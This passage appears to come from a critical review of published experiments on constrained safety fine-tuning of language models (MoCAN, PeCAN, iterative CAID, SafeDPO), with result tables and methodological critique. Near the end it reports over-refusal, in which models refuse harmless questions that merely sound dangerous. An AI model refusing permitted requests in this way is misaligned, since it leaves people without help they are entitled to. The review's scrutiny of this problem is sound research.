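In that plot, larger multipliers generally gave a higher safety win rate and a lower helpfulness win rate. MoCAN had the highest safety of any tested method at each level of helpfulness, and PeCAN did slightly worse.

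This comparison provides little evidence about the dual calculation. The dual function only determines which point on the curve meets a given margin, so trying eight weights by hand would produce the same curve. The quality of the curve depends on the scores and the DPO fit. MoCAN had an advantage in its scores because its scoring models were trained on the larger Safe RLHF dataset, while the DPO baselines learned from the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The plot also shows only one point for each baseline, not the trade-offs it could reach with other settings.

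The safety judgments may partly measure helpfulness. The printed instructions for the safety judge begin with the task of evaluating "the helpfulness and quality" of the responses. They then list 14 kinds of harm and add that a response avoiding all of them should try to give more helpful information. A harmless but uninformative refusal could therefore lose a safety comparison to a more detailed harmless answer.

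### One-shot and iterative training in 2025

Zhang and colleagues compared one-shot training with their iterative method, CAID, which updates the multiplier between passes over the data. They used the same reference model, scoring models, dataset and $\beta$ as Huang and colleagues, and set margins from 3 to 9. The table gives average gains over the reference model on the test prompts, with 95% intervals for safety.

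| Margin | Safety, iterative | Safety, one-shot | Helpfulness, iterative | Helpfulness, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.47 (2.75 to 4.19) | 0.35 (0.02 to 0.68) | 9.27 | 7.33 |
| 4 | 3.47 (2.75 to 4.19) | 1.88 (1.53 to 2.22) | 9.27 | 7.48 |
| 5 | 5.76 (5.04 to 6.48) | 2.29 (1.94 to 2.63) | 9.77 | 7.25 |
| 6 | 6.15 (5.45 to 6.85) | 5.23 (4.87 to 5.60) | 8.85 | 8.43 |
| 7 | 7.14 (6.44 to 7.84) | 6.50 (6.10 to 6.89) | 8.63 | 6.93 |
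| 8 | 8.73 (8.06 to 9.40) | 9.29 (8.87 to 9.70) | 7.04 | 4.39 |
| 9 | 11.42 (10.97 to 11.87) | 9.57 (9.16 to 9.98) | 6.88 | 4.27 |

The one-shot models fell short of the target at margins from 3 to 7 and exceeded it at 8 and 9. None of their intervals contains the target. They fell short by more than 2 points at each of the three smallest margins, and the model with a margin of 3 was barely safer than the reference model. On average, the one-shot models missed the target by 1.5 points and the iterative models by 0.7. The iterative models met the margin in six of the seven cases, compared with two for the one-shot models.

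Zhang and colleagues write that the iterative method is closer to the target at every margin, but in their own results for a margin of 9, the iterative model overshot by 2.4 points and the one-shot model by 0.6. The iterative results for margins 3 and 4 are identical to three decimal places, including the intervals, so the table has only six distinct iterative results. Either one model was used for both margins or someone copied a row by mistake.

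The iterative models' safety intervals are roughly twice as wide as the one-shot models' at margins from 3 to 6. If both methods used the same number of test responses, the iterative models' safety scores must be much more spread out. A model can then have an average gain near the target and still give more very unsafe responses. At a margin of 5, however, Zhang and colleagues found that the iterative model gave fewer responses scoring below −20 than the reference model did, and more scoring near 20.

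Training noise probably explains some of the misses. As the margin rises from 5 to 6 to 7, the one-shot models' helpfulness gain rises from 7.25 to 8.43, then falls to 6.93. A smooth trade-off between helpfulness and safety would not produce this jump, so separate runs may differ by a point or so. Noise of that size could account for the misses at 6, 7 and 9, but three consecutive shortfalls of more than 2 points are harder to explain by chance.

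### Why the two one-shot results disagree

The same method, used with models of the same names, predicted gains accurately in 2024 but poorly in 2025. In a straight line fitted to the eight results from 2024, each additional point of predicted gain corresponded to about 0.9 points of measured gain. In 2025, each additional point of margin corresponded to about 1.7 points of measured gain.

The 2024 models took roughly 5,100 updates, while the 2025 one-shot models took roughly 3,400, in four passes with batches of 32. Stopping too early could explain the shortfalls at small margins but not the overshoot at a margin of 8.

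The safety scores in the two experiments also appear not to have been comparable. In 2024, a multiplier of 1.13 corresponded to a margin of 4.2, and 2.0 to a margin of 5.4. Zhang and colleagues plot multipliers for margins from 1 to 10, and with enough responses per prompt these all lie between about 0.2 and 1.2. So similar multipliers corresponded to a predicted gain of about 4 points in one experiment and up to 10 in the other. The plotted safety scores also cover a wider range in 2025, from −50 to 30 instead of −20 to 20. The prompts, the responses or the way the code computes the scores must have differed in a way that the setup descriptions do not mention.

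Because of this difference, a margin of 5 is a different requirement in each experiment. The 2025 result still counts against one-shot training, because Zhang and colleagues computed the multiplier and measured the gain within one setup. But it is unclear whether the result is due to the method, as their theory of network limits suggests, or to that particular implementation.

Too few sampled responses would not explain the shortfalls, since at positive margins a small sample tends to make the model safer than required.

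### What the iterative method's advantage comes from

To make the comparison fair, Zhang and colleagues ran both methods for four passes over the data with the same learning rate, and started the iterative method from the one-shot multiplier. The iterative method generated new responses between passes but used them only to update the multiplier, and its training pairs still came from the fixed dataset.

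The iterative models lie on a better trade-off curve than the one-shot models. A better multiplier alone should only have moved them closer to the targets along the same curve. The iterative model with a margin of 9 is about as helpful as the one-shot model with a margin of 7, but its safety gain is 4.9 points higher. When the two are compared at the same margin, the iterative model is always more helpful, and it is also safer at every margin except 8.

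A different multiplier cannot do this on its own, since raising it trades helpfulness for safety. There are at least three other possible causes:

- The iterative models may have moved further from the reference model. A larger KL divergence can buy more of both scores, and the results tables do not include it.
- Each new multiplier requires new pseudo-preferences. The one-shot model sees the same random labels four times and can memorize them, while the iterative model gets fresh labels on every pass.
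- If each pass is a separate DPO run, the learning rate returns to its peak before each one. The one-shot model's learning rate rises and falls only once.

A useful control would be to train a one-shot model for four passes with the multiplier $\lambda$ fixed at the iterative run's final value, using new labels and restarting the learning rate for each pass. If this model matched the iterative one, changing $\lambda$ during training would have contributed nothing beyond its final value. A second control could follow the same procedure with $\lambda$ fixed at the one-shot value, to show how much of the improvement comes from the training procedure.

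Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini to score the two methods' responses to the Safe RLHF evaluation prompts. At most margins, it tended to rate the iterative model higher on both helpfulness and safety. They repeated the comparison with 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, which tests whether a model can be led to misbehave. The iterative models scored higher on safety at every margin and on helpfulness at every margin except 7. The results again appear only as plotted points, each showing the share of prompts on which the iterative model scored strictly higher. If there are many ties, the iterative model can win with a share below 50%.

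A few published responses from the models with a margin of 7 are consistent with this. When asked how to launder money or bully someone online, the one-shot model gave detailed lists of methods, while the iterative model declined to help. The one-shot model gave these plainly harmful answers despite a large average safety gain of 6.5 points. These examples are hand-picked, so they cannot show how often either model fails.

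### Harmlessness and humor constraints together

Zhang and colleagues also tested the iterative method with two constraints. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, then trained it for helpfulness with separate margins on harmlessness and humor. Small GPT-2 models scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and a separate classifier scored humor. They tried 14 pairs of margins, updated the model three times for each, and tested every result on 2,000 prompts. Five of the 14 are shown here.

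| Required harmlessness, humor | Measured harmlessness | Measured humor | Helpfulness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| 0.30, 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.95, 0.55 | 1.03 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| 1.00, 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.21 | −0.02 |

In seven of the 14 cases, the measured averages met both margins. In four more, one average fell short, but the target was inside its 95% interval. In the remaining three, at least one average fell short and the target was outside its interval. Zhang and colleagues' description of the constraints as "generally satisfied" is fair for most of the range, but not for the first two rows of the table.

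The model in the last row gains 1.08 in harmlessness and 1.21 in humor, so the network can represent a policy that meets the second row's margins of 0.30 and 1.20. The second row's model more likely failed because three rounds were too few to find the right multipliers or to train fully at them. The same holds for the first row, since the model trained for margins of 0.50 and 0.50 meets both of the first row's requirements.

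The helpfulness gain falls from 1.11 to slightly below zero as the requirements become stricter. The published results for this task include only iterative models, so they do not show whether one-shot training would have done worse.

### Results with a different safety model

Kim and colleagues trained MoCAN and PeCAN with Huang and colleagues' public code, again starting from Alpaca-7B and using PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They scored the results with the later Beaver models, which neither method used in training. A response counts as harmless if its cost is at most zero, and average harmlessness is the negative of the average cost. On the helpfulness scale, Kim and colleagues' own fine-tuned starting model scores 0, and the same model after DPO on helpfulness labels scores 10.

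| Model | Helpfulness | Harmless responses | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCAN, $\lambda=0.1$ | 5.97 | 40.5% | −1.64 |
| MoCAN, $\lambda=0.5$ | 6.51 | 40.13% | −1.59 |
| MoCAN, $\lambda=0.9$ | 6.02 | 45.13% | −0.91 |
| MoCAN, $\lambda=2.0$ | 5.97 | 49.75% | −0.24 |
| PeCAN, $\lambda=0.15$ | 5.35 | 48.38% | −0.38 |
| PeCAN, $\lambda=1.0$ | 0.85 | 87.88% | 3.94 |
| PeCAN, $\lambda=3.2$ | 0.61 | 90.63% | 4.33 |
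| DPO, safety labels | 1.04 | 76.82% | 3.21 |
| DPO, pairs with a safe winner | 9.04 | 50.5% | −0.19 |
| SafeDPO | 4.86 | 97.24% | 5.92 |

Raising MoCAN's multiplier from 0.1 to 2.0 improved average harmlessness by only 1.4 points on the later safety model. Huang and colleagues had predicted a 6.8-point difference and measured about 6.4 with the first safety model, which was used in training. The later model may use a different scale, but PeCAN gained 4.7 points on it, so a compressed scale does not fully explain MoCAN's small gain. MoCAN's helpfulness also hardly changed, although a multiplier 20 times larger should have reduced it. Much of the original gain may have been specific to the first safety model, or the retrained models may have differed from the originals. Scoring the retrained models with the first safety model as well would distinguish between these explanations.

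The constraint requires only an average gain in safety over Alpaca-7B, so the low share of harmless responses does not in itself violate it. Kim and colleagues' table has no entry for Alpaca-7B before alignment, so readers cannot calculate the gain under the new safety model. Still, the result shows that a developer who wants nearly all responses to be harmless cannot rely on the margins Huang and colleagues tested.

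PeCAN reached a much higher share of harmless responses, but at the two larger multipliers it lost almost all of its helpfulness gain. Where the methods are comparable, MoCAN is slightly ahead. At $\lambda=2.0$, it narrowly beats PeCAN at $\lambda=0.15$ on all three measures, which is consistent with the GPT-4 Turbo comparison by Huang and colleagues. The multipliers are not comparable between methods because PeCAN's implied scores have different units.

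SafeDPO was safer than every MoCAN and PeCAN model in the table and more helpful than PeCAN at its two larger multipliers. DPO trained on pairs with a safe preferred response was about as safe as MoCAN at $\lambda=2.0$ and considerably more helpful. Neither comparison is entirely fair, because SafeDPO and the DPO baselines started from a version of Alpaca-7B that Kim and colleagues had already fine-tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. Kim and colleagues also developed SafeDPO, and its ban on unsafe responses directly targets the share of harmless responses, while MoCAN targets an average.

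Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, including newer Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Between 95.5% and 97.9% of the responses were harmless. They ran MoCAN and PeCAN only on Alpaca-7B.

### Measuring helpfulness on dangerous prompts

The automated helpfulness scores did not match human ratings. Kim and colleagues asked five people to rate the helpfulness of responses to 100 of the test questions while ignoring safety. The raters judged 86.8% of the fine-tuned starting model's responses helpful, against about 50% for both Safe RLHF and SafeDPO. The Beaver reward model and GPT-4 had rated the starting model as less helpful than the safety-trained ones.

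Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal to different definitions of helpfulness. In the dataset, a safe reply to a dangerous question is often labeled as the more helpful one, while their human judges counted a direct answer as helpful even if it was harmful. This especially affects the 2025 comparison, because GPT-4o mini judged helpfulness on the same dangerous prompts as safety. An iterative model that refused more often could have won on both measures if GPT-4o mini also counted refusals as more helpful.

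Harmless questions that sound dangerous avoid this ambiguity, since refusing them is clearly unhelpful. Kim and colleagues tested methods on 250 such questions from the XSTest benchmark. SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of them, and the other methods tested refused between 0% and 4%. The test did not include MoCAN or PeCAN, so it is unclear how much of either method's safety gain comes from unnecessary refusals.
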